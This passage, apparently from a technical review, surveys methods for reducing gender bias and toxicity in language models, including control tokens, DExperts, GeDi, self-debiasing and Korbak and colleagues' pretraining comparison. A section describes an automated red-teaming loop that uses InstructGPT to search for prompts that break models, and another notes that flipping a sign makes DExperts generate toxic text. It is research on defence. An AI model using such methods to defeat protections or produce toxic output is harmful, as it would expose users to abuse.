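| f0 m1 (male only) | 6.3–7.2% | 96–98% | 10.6 |
| f1 m0 (female only) | 4.8–5.8% | 7–16% | 10.6 |
| f1 m1 (both) | 8.8–9.6% | 49–55% | 9.8 |

The control tokens f0 m0 and f1 m1 produce very different text, although both could count as gender-neutral. With f0 m0, the model uses hardly any gendered words, and those it does use are still mostly male in three of the four groups. With f1 m1, it uses male and female words about equally, but far too often. Gendered words make up about 9 percent of its text, compared with roughly 2 percent of the human replies, and fewer than 5 percent of human replies mention both genders.

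In ordinary balanced conversation, most replies would mention no gender, and the rest would mention women about as often as men. A developer could approximate this by drawing the token at random for each reply, choosing f1 m0 slightly more often than f0 m1 because f1 m0 produces fewer gendered words. This would be sensible because balance is a property of many replies together, so no label on a single reply can record it. Dinan and colleagues don't report trying this approach.

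A token can also make a reply fit the conversation less well. In the example about the new mother, the baseline generated "i am sorry father", which seems right because the father has just spoken. The combined model, given f1 m0, generated "i am sorry mother".

### Offensive replies, human ratings and a replication

A classifier flagged 14.3 percent of the baseline's replies as offensive, 13.0 percent of the human ones and 10.4 percent of the combined model's. Dinan and colleagues also asked people to compare conversations with the baseline and the combined model, which always received f0 m0. The raters found the two equally engaging but had more trouble guessing the combined model's gender. This confirms that the token removed signs of gender. It is weaker evidence that the token reduced sexism, because a speaker of unknown gender can still be sexist.

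In the replication, Eaton and Naghavi confirmed that the tokens control gendered words. With matching tokens, the male share was 94 percent when the human reply had only male words and 5 percent when it had only female words. But their baseline was already fairly balanced, with a male share of 42 to 52 percent. They suggest a different word list or a different rule for ending training might explain this. The evidence that the tokens work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model exaggerates the imbalance in its data.

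The new conversations also added little. Without them, word overlap fell only from 15.56 to 15.31, and the other measures changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Swapping words and adding tokens require no new writing, so using just those two methods would usually be the better choice.

### Control without avoidance

This training does not mark any of the four kinds of reply as wrong. The same model writes almost only male words with one token and mostly female words with another, and the developer decides which is desirable. A developer who changes their mind only has to change the token. But the model has learned to control a feature of its text rather than to avoid a fault.

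A toxicity label works the same way. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) shows this with 400-million-parameter models trained from scratch on Reddit. Some learned from replies that a classifier had labelled with a "Safe" or "Unsafe" token, and others learned tokens for conversational styles.

| Token supplied | Replies that a classifier flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
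| Safe | 6.1% |
| Calm | 3.8% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% |
| Hostile | 81.4% |

"Calm" worked better than "Safe", so a token that describes tone can reduce offensive text more than one that describes offensiveness. Filtering out unsafe examples removed 30 percent of the training data. The classifier flagged 5.8 percent of replies from a model of the same size trained on the rest, almost the same as with the "Safe" token. We would expect this if the good label mainly reproduces the effect of a filter.

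The timing seems to matter too. Adding the safety tokens to a 2.7-billion-parameter model only during fine-tuning reduced the flagged share from 10.0 to just 8.0 percent. The models also differed in size and starting point, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

Xu, Ju and colleagues then tested several models on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Human judges found 62.2 percent of replies acceptable without a token, 60.0 percent with "Calm" and 21.1 percent with "Hostile". "Hostile" thus made the model much worse under provocation, but "Calm" did not make it better. The difference between "Calm" and no token is too small to be meaningful with so few conversations. They did not include "Safe" in this test.

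Two other approaches did better there. One replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a change of subject, which raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's share of acceptable replies from 55.0 percent to between 75.6 and 78.3 percent. The other checked the conversation with a separate classifier trained on similar provocations, and reached 94.4 percent. The first approach trains the model in what to do when someone is offensive, whereas a control token only specifies what kind of reply to write.

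In the larger model, with Reddit conversations as prompts, the gender tokens f0 m0 cut the share of replies with a male word from 10.4 to 4.4 percent, and the share with a female word from 2.7 to 1.5 percent. Perplexity rose from 8.8 to 9.7, but raters found the model just as engaging. The share of acceptable replies under provocation hardly changed, at 55.6 percent.

The share of flagged replies fell from 10.0 to 5.3 percent with the f0 m0 token. A likely explanation is that many offensive replies contain gendered words, so a model that avoids these words also writes fewer offensive replies. It is less likely that the classifier flags gendered words themselves, as some classifiers do with identity terms, because the other three tokens made gendered words far more common and the flagged share stayed between 8.6 and 9.8 percent.

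### What word counts miss

The simplest measure of gender bias in generated text adds up the words on a list for each group:

$$\text{representation}(g) = \sum_{Y} \sum_{w \in L_g} C(w, Y)$$

Here $L_g$ is the list for group *g*, and $C(w, Y)$ is the number of times word *w* appears in text *Y*. This measure is still used in *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring fairness, under the name "demographic representation".

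The measure depends on which words are on the lists. The lists that Dinan and colleagues used lacked "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT, but included adjectives, apparently some that are merely associated with a gender. In the published examples, "You are sweet!" is in the female group and "You too violent. Lets call a truce" is in the male group, although neither contains a word for a man or a woman. If the lists do include such adjectives, asking for female words could encourage stereotypes, and the four labels are less neutral than they look.

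A longer list of gendered words wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that dialogue can express stereotypes without them. In one LIGHT conversation, a wife talks to a merchant about dust and cleaning, and the merchant tells her that they should both do their jobs. Counting gendered words doesn't detect the stereotype here. Human reviewers may miss stereotypes too. Three annotators checked the character descriptions for offensive content, and none flagged the farmer's wife who says her husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty".

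Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, found the same problem in a chatbot's conversations with a copy of itself. They had one copy introduce itself with a name, and compared about a million conversations by the gender associated with that name. "Mall", "fashion" and "romance" were more common after women's names, and "finance", "poker" and "engineering" after men's. All of these words could appear in a reply labelled f0 m0. The overall effect was small, though. For the most strongly gendered names, a classifier guessed the gender correctly from a line of the conversation only 1.5 percentage points more often than chance.

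Such differences can also appear in tone. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) give an example of a chatbot that responds with the pity quoted in the title when a user says she is a woman who is hard of hearing. They used a classifier to sort replies into 217 styles and measured how much the mix of styles varied with the user's description. Further training to reduce this bias lowered one chatbot's score on this measure from 3.04 to 2.66, so much of the difference remained.

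Newer work confirms that word counts can leave out most of the relevant text. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared messages that a language model wrote for women and for men, and found that only 11 to 13 percent contained words that identified a gender. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that a collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns still linked stereotypically female traits to women.

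A better measure compares all the other words:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid f)}{P(w \mid m)}$$

$P(w \mid f)$ is how often word *w* occurs in text generated for women, and $P(w \mid m)$ is the same for men. If "mall" is twice as common in text for women as in text for men, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this score to German text after removing gendered endings from nouns, so that the score would reflect what the text was about. The score can detect the stereotypes that Smith and Williams found, but someone still has to judge which differences are harmful.

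### What has replaced the tokens

Recent work on gender bias mostly uses methods other than control tokens. The simplest alternative is an instruction in the prompt, which needs no training but doesn't seem reliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model, with various prompts and measured how closely its bias followed the bias it started with. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias consistently broke this link.

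Other methods change the model's internal activity while it generates text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons linked to feminine, masculine and gender-neutral wording in two open models, then activated or blocked them. This changed the gender of a sentence while keeping its meaning, and did so more precisely than the existing methods it was compared with. The method controls gender as the four tokens do, but it also works on models that were not trained with those tokens.

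A developer can also enforce a rule during generation. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model write sentences about occupations and required each one to contain both an "agentic" word, about drive or competence, and a "communal" word, about care for others. This resembles f1 m1, except that the model cannot ignore the rule. It also targets the traits that stereotypes assign to men and women, rather than gendered words. The study concluded that supervised training could teach this kind of control, but that learning from preferences failed.

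Researchers still swap gendered words, now taking context into account, although the effects can be small. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the most common number of female words among the 20 likeliest next words fell from 13 to 12, and the number of male words rose from 7 to 8.

Word lists are also still in use. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) steers a model's internal activity but defines each gender by 11 entries, such as "she" and "woman". *Guilt by Association* (2026) makes better use of an even shorter list. It measures how far a concept in the prompt shifts the model's next-word prediction from "he" or "male" towards "she" or "female", compared with a control prompt. The list only has to cover the model's gender prediction, so the stereotype can be about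 anything.

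## Subtracting a model trained on toxic text when generating

With control tokens, the model that writes for users has also learned to write the bad text. A developer can instead train a separate model on the bad text and use its predictions only as a guide to what to avoid. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) does this with an anti-expert trained on toxic text, alongside an expert trained on harmless text. Both models adjust the main model's predictions while it writes, without changing its parameters.

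### The formula

All three models read the same text and compute a logit for every possible next token. The method then combines the logits:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z$ comes from the main model, $z^{+}$ from the expert and $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose only "idiot" and "optimist" can follow "You are such an", and α is 2.

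| Model | Logit for "idiot" | Logit for "optimist" | Probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Anti-expert | 2 | 0.5 | 82% |
| All three combined | 2 + 2(1 − 2) = 0 | 1 + 2(2 − 0.5) = 4 | 2% |

The combination makes "idiot" much rarer than even the expert would. The reason is easier to see when the formula is written with probabilities:

$$\tilde{P} \propto P\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

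"Idiot" is about a third as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, so its probability falls to about a ninth of its original value. "Optimist" is four times as likely under the expert, so its probability grows 16-fold. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one gives the 2 percent.

Whatever the two helper models have in common cancels out. Both learned from online comments, so both give higher probability to words typical of comments, and the ratio does not affect those words. The ratio can also reflect signals that no list of bad words would contain. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a man grabs something after a woman rejects his advance. The anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, although both words are harmless on their own.

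The ratio is unreliable for very unlikely tokens, so the method considers only the main model's most probable tokens, enough to make up 90 percent of the probability.

### What DExperts achieved

The main model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues made the helpers by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of three sizes on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments (10.3 million tokens) that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic.

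They tested the combination on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, generating 25 continuations for each. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and measured the perplexity of the output with a larger GPT-2. The last column shows variety, measured as the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of output | Variety |
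|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Main model and anti-expert, no expert | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| All three, small helpers (124M) | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| All three, large helpers (774M) | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The full method cut the probability of toxic text by about three quarters with hardly any loss of variety. Small helper models reduced toxicity as much as large ones did, but they made the text less fluent by this measure.

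Human raters also compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. They found the output as fluent as GPT-2's, and judged it less toxic 10 percent more often than they judged GPT-2's less toxic. This effect is much smaller than the one measured with Perspective API, though comparing pairs may understate it, as with Quark.

### What the toxic text contributes

The version without an expert is the most informative one for the question of whether bad text can teach avoidance. It uses the main model's own logits in place of the expert's:

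$$\tilde{z} = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^{-}$$

The only new information here comes from toxic comments, yet toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.191. The expert alone, trained on almost nine times as much text, all of it harmless, barely improved on GPT-2. So in this experiment, examples of what to avoid helped more than examples of what to imitate.

They helped less without the expert, however. In the two-word example, both logits become 2, so the probability of "idiot" falls only to 50 percent. The output was also less fluent and less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast. The main model learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments, so subtracting the anti-expert probably penalises ordinary comment style as well as insults.

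Bad examples also don't show a model what to write instead, a weakness shared by the unlikelihood loss. Liu and colleagues tested this by steering GPT-2 towards positive text with helpers trained on movie reviews. After prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, steering with the anti-expert alone produced positive text 4 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent with both helpers. Avoiding toxicity is easier in this respect because almost any harmless continuation will do.

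The method needs little bad text. With helpers trained on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, DExperts reduced toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method it was compared with. Fine-tuning took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

The helpers also reduced toxicity in GPT-3 Ada, a model they were not built from. OpenAI's interface gave Liu and colleagues only the 100 most probable next tokens, but reweighting these was enough to cut toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. GPT-3 Ada had never trained on these comments as examples of bad text, so labelled toxic text can help steer a model that hasn't learned from the labels.

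These results don't show whether a model should itself be trained on toxic text, because GPT-2's training data already included a good deal of it, unlabelled, and Liu and colleagues did not try a main model trained on filtered text. Pairing a filtered main model with an anti-expert would be attractive, since the developer could keep toxic text out of the main model and still use it in the anti-expert. But a filtered model might have less toxicity left to remove.

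### GeDi: one helper with two control tokens

A single helper can supply both opinions if it has learned control tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters on toxic and non-toxic comments, each with its label in front. While a larger GPT-2 writes, the helper runs once with the good label and once with the bad one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text is good if it continues with a particular word. When both labels are equally common, this is

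$$P(\text{good} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{good})}{P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{good}) + P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The method multiplies the main model's probability for each word by a power of this number. It also drops words with low values and adjusts the formula for the length of the text.

Suppose the expert and anti-expert in the earlier example were the two labels of one such helper. The probability that the text is good would be 25 percent if its first word were "idiot" and 80 percent if it were "optimist". Unlike the ratio in DExperts, this probability can't exceed 1, so words that are all clearly harmless roughly keep their original probabilities relative to each other. It also depends on everything written so far, whereas DExperts compares the helpers only on the next token.

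Human raters scored toxicity from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2's text averaged 1.45, and the guided text averaged 1.13 or 1.17, depending on how Krause and colleagues had trained the helper. The guidance did not reduce language quality. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GeDi had a toxicity probability of 0.217, worse than DExperts, and a perplexity of 60.

Krause and colleagues also showed why contrasting two labels can work better than generating from the good one alone. They trained a helper model on positive and negative movie reviews, then prompted it with the openings of book chapters. When the helper generated text from the positive label, raters thought 55 percent of the results looked like movie reviews. When it only guided GPT-2, the figure was 2 percent, and the text was also more positive. The contrast had removed the style of movie reviews, which both labels shared. A control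 token trained on a narrow collection of text may therefore be more useful for guiding another model than for generating text directly.

### Self-debiasing: asking the model for the bad continuation

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did without a helper. They ran the same model twice, once on the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence in front that announces bad text, such as "The following text contains a threat". Words that become more likely with this sentence are suspect. If Δ is a word's ordinary probability minus its probability after the sentence, the method leaves the word alone when Δ is zero or more, and otherwise multiplies its probability by

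$$e^{\lambda\Delta}$$

Suppose the sentence raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.20 to 0.50. With λ = 10, the factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. A harmless word that rises from 0.10 to 0.12 keeps 82 percent of its probability, but at λ = 100 it would keep only 14 percent. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often suppresses harmless words too aggressively. It can also miss rare bad words because it subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them. A word that rises tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001 would keep 91 percent of its probability even at λ = 100.

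They used 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and measured how often the output showed each of six faults, including threats and profanity. For the largest GPT-2, the share of outputs showing a fault, averaged over the six, fell from 39.4 to 28.8 percent at λ = 10, with almost no change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. At λ = 100 the share fell to 17.6 percent, but perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4. For 100 of the prompts, human raters found toxic language in 39.0 percent of the ordinary continuations and 19.7 percent of the corrected ones, and noticed no loss of fluency.

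Asking directly for harmless text, though seemingly simpler, would pull the model towards the topic that the request mentions. People rarely say that a text is not racist, for example, unless it has something to do with race. The models of the time also handled negation badly.

Self-debiasing works only if the model can recognize bad text. When Schick and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a text had one of the six faults, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while the largest was right 72.7 percent of the time. They also tested three models that fill in missing words, measuring how often each preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences. An unbiased model would do so 50 percent of the time.

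| Model | Before | After self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| BERT-large | 59.7% | 56.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.5% | 58.8% |

RoBERTa improved most, and Schick and colleagues suggest that this is because it had trained on much more biased web text. But the same text had presumably made it more biased to begin with, and even after the correction it was slightly worse than the other two models.

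### Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

The subtracted model needs no training on bad text if it already has more of the fault than the main model. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) therefore subtracted the log-probabilities of a 125-million-parameter model from those of a 13-billion-parameter model, without further training of either. Across the paper's experiments, raters preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method.

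For example, a large model gives repetitive text a higher average log-probability per token (−0.79) than human text (−3.20), so searching for the most probable text produces repetition. This gap is even wider in the small model, so after the subtraction, human text scores higher (0.62) than repetitive text (0.21).

Subtraction alone can favor the wrong token, however. After the first half of the word "unicorn", both models give the second half a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is almost zero. An absurd token with a probability of three in a billion can score far higher if the small model gives it an even lower probability. The method therefore allows only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top token. Without this rule, a measure of similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

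The subtracted model should have the same faults as the main model, but to a greater degree. Li and colleagues got worse text when they subtracted a crude model that uses only the last two words, because it made different kinds of mistakes. For the same reason, an anti-expert works best alongside an expert trained on similar text.

### What the subtraction costs

Helper models slow generation because each one has to process every token. GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation by itself, 0.186 seconds with small helpers and 0.334 seconds with large ones. GeDi made a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters about 60 percent slower. The relative slowdown should shrink as the main model grows, provided that small helpers still work. Self-debiasing needs another pass through the full model, rather than a small helper, for every fault it targets.

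Words that are common in toxic comments lose probability wherever they appear, including in harmless text. If a word is six times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, then at α = 2 the formula divides its probability by 36 before rescaling. Words for minority groups are at particular risk because of the biased labels described earlier. GeDi produced the widest gap between dialects that Xu and colleagues measured.

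The developer has to keep a model that is good at writing toxic text, and reversing the sign of α makes the whole system generate such text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. As with control tokens, the protection is easy to remove once the main model is public, because users can run it without the helper models. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can adjust α or replace the anti-expert without retraining the main model.

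An anti-expert's logits can be subtracted from a model's only if both divide text into the same tokens, so a developer whose models use different tokenizers needs several anti-experts. Other languages also need their own anti-experts. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the shortage of good multilingual experts a bottleneck.

### Recent versions

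Researchers still use the subtraction, sometimes for purposes far from the original one. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the version without an expert to models that write protein sequences, using an anti-expert trained on toxic (poisonous) proteins.

Other methods try to avoid using a separate toxic model. *DSCD* (2025) predicts toxic words from the main model's internal layers and subtracts that prediction. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the logits.

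DExperts is no longer the most effective method of this kind. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a toxicity probability of 0.015 for a method that looks ahead at how the text might continue, and 0.128 for DExperts. The DExperts figure matches the one from 2021, when unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.520, but the newer paper reports only 0.254 for GPT-2. A fairer comparison is the reduction in toxicity from each year's GPT-2 score, which was 94 percent for the new method and 75 percent for DExperts.

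### Using the subtraction to make training data

A developer can also run the subtraction once, save the text it produces and train other models on that text. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on hate speech, then generated text that the original GPT-2 found much more probable than the toxic copy did. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three larger models from other families on this text. The larger models did not need their own anti-experts, and none of the four ran more slowly afterwards.

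Their explanation is that a small change in parameters changes a text's log-probability roughly in proportion to how well the change lines up with the text's gradient, the direction that makes the text more probable:

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx -(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Training on text with a high score on the left therefore moves the parameters away from the toxic model, in roughly the opposite direction from training on hate speech. This argument covers only small changes to the original GPT-2, so the evidence that the method works with other models is experimental.

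In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used subtraction in a three-step pipeline to rewrite toxic text while keeping its meaning.

1. A prompt asks a model of 3 billion parameters to rewrite a toxic passage.
2. A toxic model of 0.5 billion parameters reads along. The method lowers the logits only of tokens that the toxic model favours more than the rewriting model does. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it lowers, and the more strongly.
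3. The system writes 18 versions at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 640 of the rewritten texts and gave the models prompts about social groups. The table shows toxicity probability, based on 25 continuations scored by Detoxify.

| Model | Unmodified | DExperts | UniDetox | Full rewriting pipeline |
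|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

DExperts did much worse with GPT-2 here than in its original tests. The tests used different prompts, classifiers and toxic training text, so a large reduction in toxicity on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

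The subtraction's contribution to the rewriting varied by model. It was essential for GPT2-XL, where training on text rewritten with the prompt alone gave 0.48 and adding the subtraction gave 0.26. For the other three models, the prompt alone gave between 0.18 and 0.25, and ordinary contrastive decoding slightly beat the full pipeline on LLaMA2-7B. When the rewriting model had 7 billion parameters, the subtraction made almost no difference. Stronger models can apparently rewrite toxic text well enough when prompted, so the subtraction may matter less as models improve.

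The fine-tuned models also wrote much less varied text. For GPT2-XL, the measure of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The reductions in toxicity are probably overstated, because Detoxify both selected the rewritten texts and scored the models trained on them.

Another problem with rewriting hate speech while keeping its meaning is that the meaning itself may be hateful. In one published rewrite, the speaker still feels uneasy whenever a black man enters his bookshop, but now says so politely. A toxicity classifier may accept such a passage, and a model trained on it could learn the prejudice without the insults.

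Shao and colleagues present the pipeline as a way to clean pretraining data, but all their models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text. Testing that use would require pretraining one model on a rewritten corpus and another on a filtered one.

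## Five ways of using the same labels, compared

Filtering, control tokens and the unlikelihood loss can all use the same scored text. Korbak and colleagues compared them by training small models from scratch with each method. They also tested two methods that keep bad text but give it less weight, and used ordinary training as the baseline.

### The set-up

Every model had 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the most efficient amount for that size. Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison for three kinds of unwanted text.

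| Task | Training text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a mixed corpus | Detoxify's probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Personal data | The same kind of documents | Email addresses, phone numbers, names and similar items per character |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files | Breaches of Python's official style guide per character |

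The personal-data score is crude. It also counts names of places and organisations, so a model can improve its score by never mentioning Paris.

### Giving bad text less weight

Reward-weighted regression trains on every sentence but multiplies the sentence's log-probability by a weight:

$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

For toxicity, the reward *R* is minus the Detoxify score, and Korbak and colleagues set β to 1. A clean sentence with a score of 0 then has a weight of 1, and a toxic sentence with the maximum score of 1 has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The model therefore still learns to write toxic sentences, but more slowly than clean ones.

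Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts *V*, the model's own running estimate of the reward:

$$w = e^{(R-V)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model predicts a reward of −0.6 after "You are such an". A clean ending then gets a weight of 1.82, and an ending that is certain to be an insult gets 0.67. The clean ending still counts 2.7 times as much as the insult, as it did without the subtraction.

The earlier counting example, with 1,000 harmless and 500 bad continuations of "You are such an", shows how little this achieves. The table gives the probability a perfect learner would assign to "idiot".

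| Method | What happens to the bad passages | Probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The model trains on them | 34% |
| Reward- or advantage-weighted | The model trains on them with less weight | 16% |
| Filtering | The developer deletes them | 1% |
| Conditional training | The model trains on them after a bad label | 1% after the good label |
| Unlikelihood | The loss penalises them | 0.7% |

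For personal data and code style, the reward-weighted method was weaker still, because β was 10 and the rewards were small numbers per character. A 100-character sentence containing one email address would get a weight of 0.999, so training on it would be almost the same as ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues tried several settings and kept the best, but the results are weak evidence about weighting in general.

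### Scores without a prompt

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. It also had the best score for personal data. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little on the other two tasks. The two weighted methods improved only slightly on ordinary training, as we would expect from the counting example.

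For conditional training and filtering, the scores were still falling when training ended, so longer training might have lowered them further.

### What the methods did to general ability

Korbak and colleagues first measured how much each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much more capable OpenAI model. They collected 4,096 samples from GPT-3 and averaged the difference between the log-probabilities that GPT-3 and the small model assigned to each sample. For code, they used Codex, a related model for programming, instead of GPT-3. No other method beat conditional training on both this measure and the score for unwanted text in any task. Models trained on filtered data differed most from the reference model for personal data and code.

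They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks from a collection called GLUE.

| Method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
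| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

When Korbak and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, scores for most of these models varied by between half a point and a point, so the top three toxicity models are about equal. The reward-weighted toxicity model was hardly better than a model with no pretraining, but this may be due to its batch size rather than the weighting. Both weighted toxicity models trained in batches of 1,024 passages while the others used batches of 64, so the weighted models had about a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text. Both weighting methods did much better on personal data, where they used batches of 64.

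On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, conditional training slightly beat ordinary training on both tasks. The other methods mostly did worse, and the unlikelihood model for toxicity had very low accuracy.

The methods ranked differently on programming. Korbak and colleagues tested the code models on problems from HumanEval, which checks each program by running it. When the models had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering matched ordinary training. Conditional training did no better than either weighted method, and unlikelihood training did worst. Filtering had also moved the model furthest from Codex, so distance from a stronger model seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can write working code.

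None of the methods made the text collapse into repetition. Conditional training, and to a lesser degree filtering, reduced the variety of words across samples. The other three kept that variety but repeated words slightly more within a sample.

### Why unlikelihood training worked on only one task

Korbak and colleagues describe unlikelihood training as highly dependent on the task. This may be partly because they set the multiplier α to 1 for toxicity and personal data but only 0.01 for code style, which made the penalty for badly styled code very light.

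The toxicity threshold was only 0.00078. A sentence that Detoxify scored at 0.001, meaning an estimated 99.9 percent chance of being harmless, would have had all its tokens penalised at full strength. Much of the penalised text must have been ordinary prose, which would explain why the model became so bad at predicting words.

On personal data, LAMBADA accuracy matched ordinary training, but the model's score for leaked data improved only slightly. The multiplier was the same as for toxicity, so it can't explain the weak result. The reason may be that any particular name or phone number is hard to predict, and the unlikelihood loss has only a small gradient on improbable tokens.

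### Searching for prompts that break the models

Korbak and colleagues then used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as an automated attacker against each model. The attack started from a pool of hostile prompts and repeated three steps.

1. The target model writes 512 continuations of each new prompt, and the scorer rates them.
2. The procedure draws four prompts from the pool, favouring those with the worst continuations.
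3. InstructGPT reads these four as examples and writes 20 new prompts, which join the pool.

Korbak and colleagues ran each attack for ten rounds and repeated it ten times per model. For the conditionally trained models, they put the good label before the prompt, and the attacker could not remove it.

After ten rounds of attack, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. With the best toxicity prompts the attacker found, continuations had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model.

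The unlikelihood model was robust by this measure, and also on a fixed set of difficult prompts. But a model that predicts words badly may answer an insult with something too garbled to be offensive, and that would score the same as a civil reply.

Even conditional training's score of 0.16 is about 150 times the model's average score without a prompt. Average scores also kept rising for every method, with no clear plateau by the tenth round, so an attacker who ran more rounds would probably have found prompts that scored higher.

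### Does this show that labelled bad text beats filtering?

Conditional training beat filtering on toxicity with the same corpus, scorer and number of training tokens. The conditionally trained model may have learned something useful from the toxic text that filtering removed, but there are several other possible explanations.

One possibility is that the filter let toxic text through because it averaged the sentence scores over each document, so harmless sentences could offset an insult. This is unlikely except in very long documents, because the threshold was only 0.00078. In a document of 80 sentences, a single sentence scoring above 0.062 would push the average over the threshold, even if all the others scored zero. A blatant insult scoring 0.95 could get through only in a document of more than 1,200 sentences. The filtered model probably saw some toxic text, in books for example, but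 not much that Detoxify could detect.

A strict filter creates a different problem because it removes a lot of harmless text. Korbak and colleagues made up the difference by repeating what was left, so their filtered model trained on less varied text than the conditional one. How much this matters depends on the number of repeats. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) repeated 219 million tokens of safety data to fill the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, but a single pass had most of the same effect on refusals of harmful requests. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on 54 billion tokens nearly ten times and blamed the repetition for a small loss in their model's general ability.

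Filtering may also do more harm at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models trained with plenty of computation but limited text did best with no filter, and even benefited from text that looks poor. This supports keeping bad text in the corpus, but the study measured capability, and a model trained on unmarked toxic text will still imitate it.

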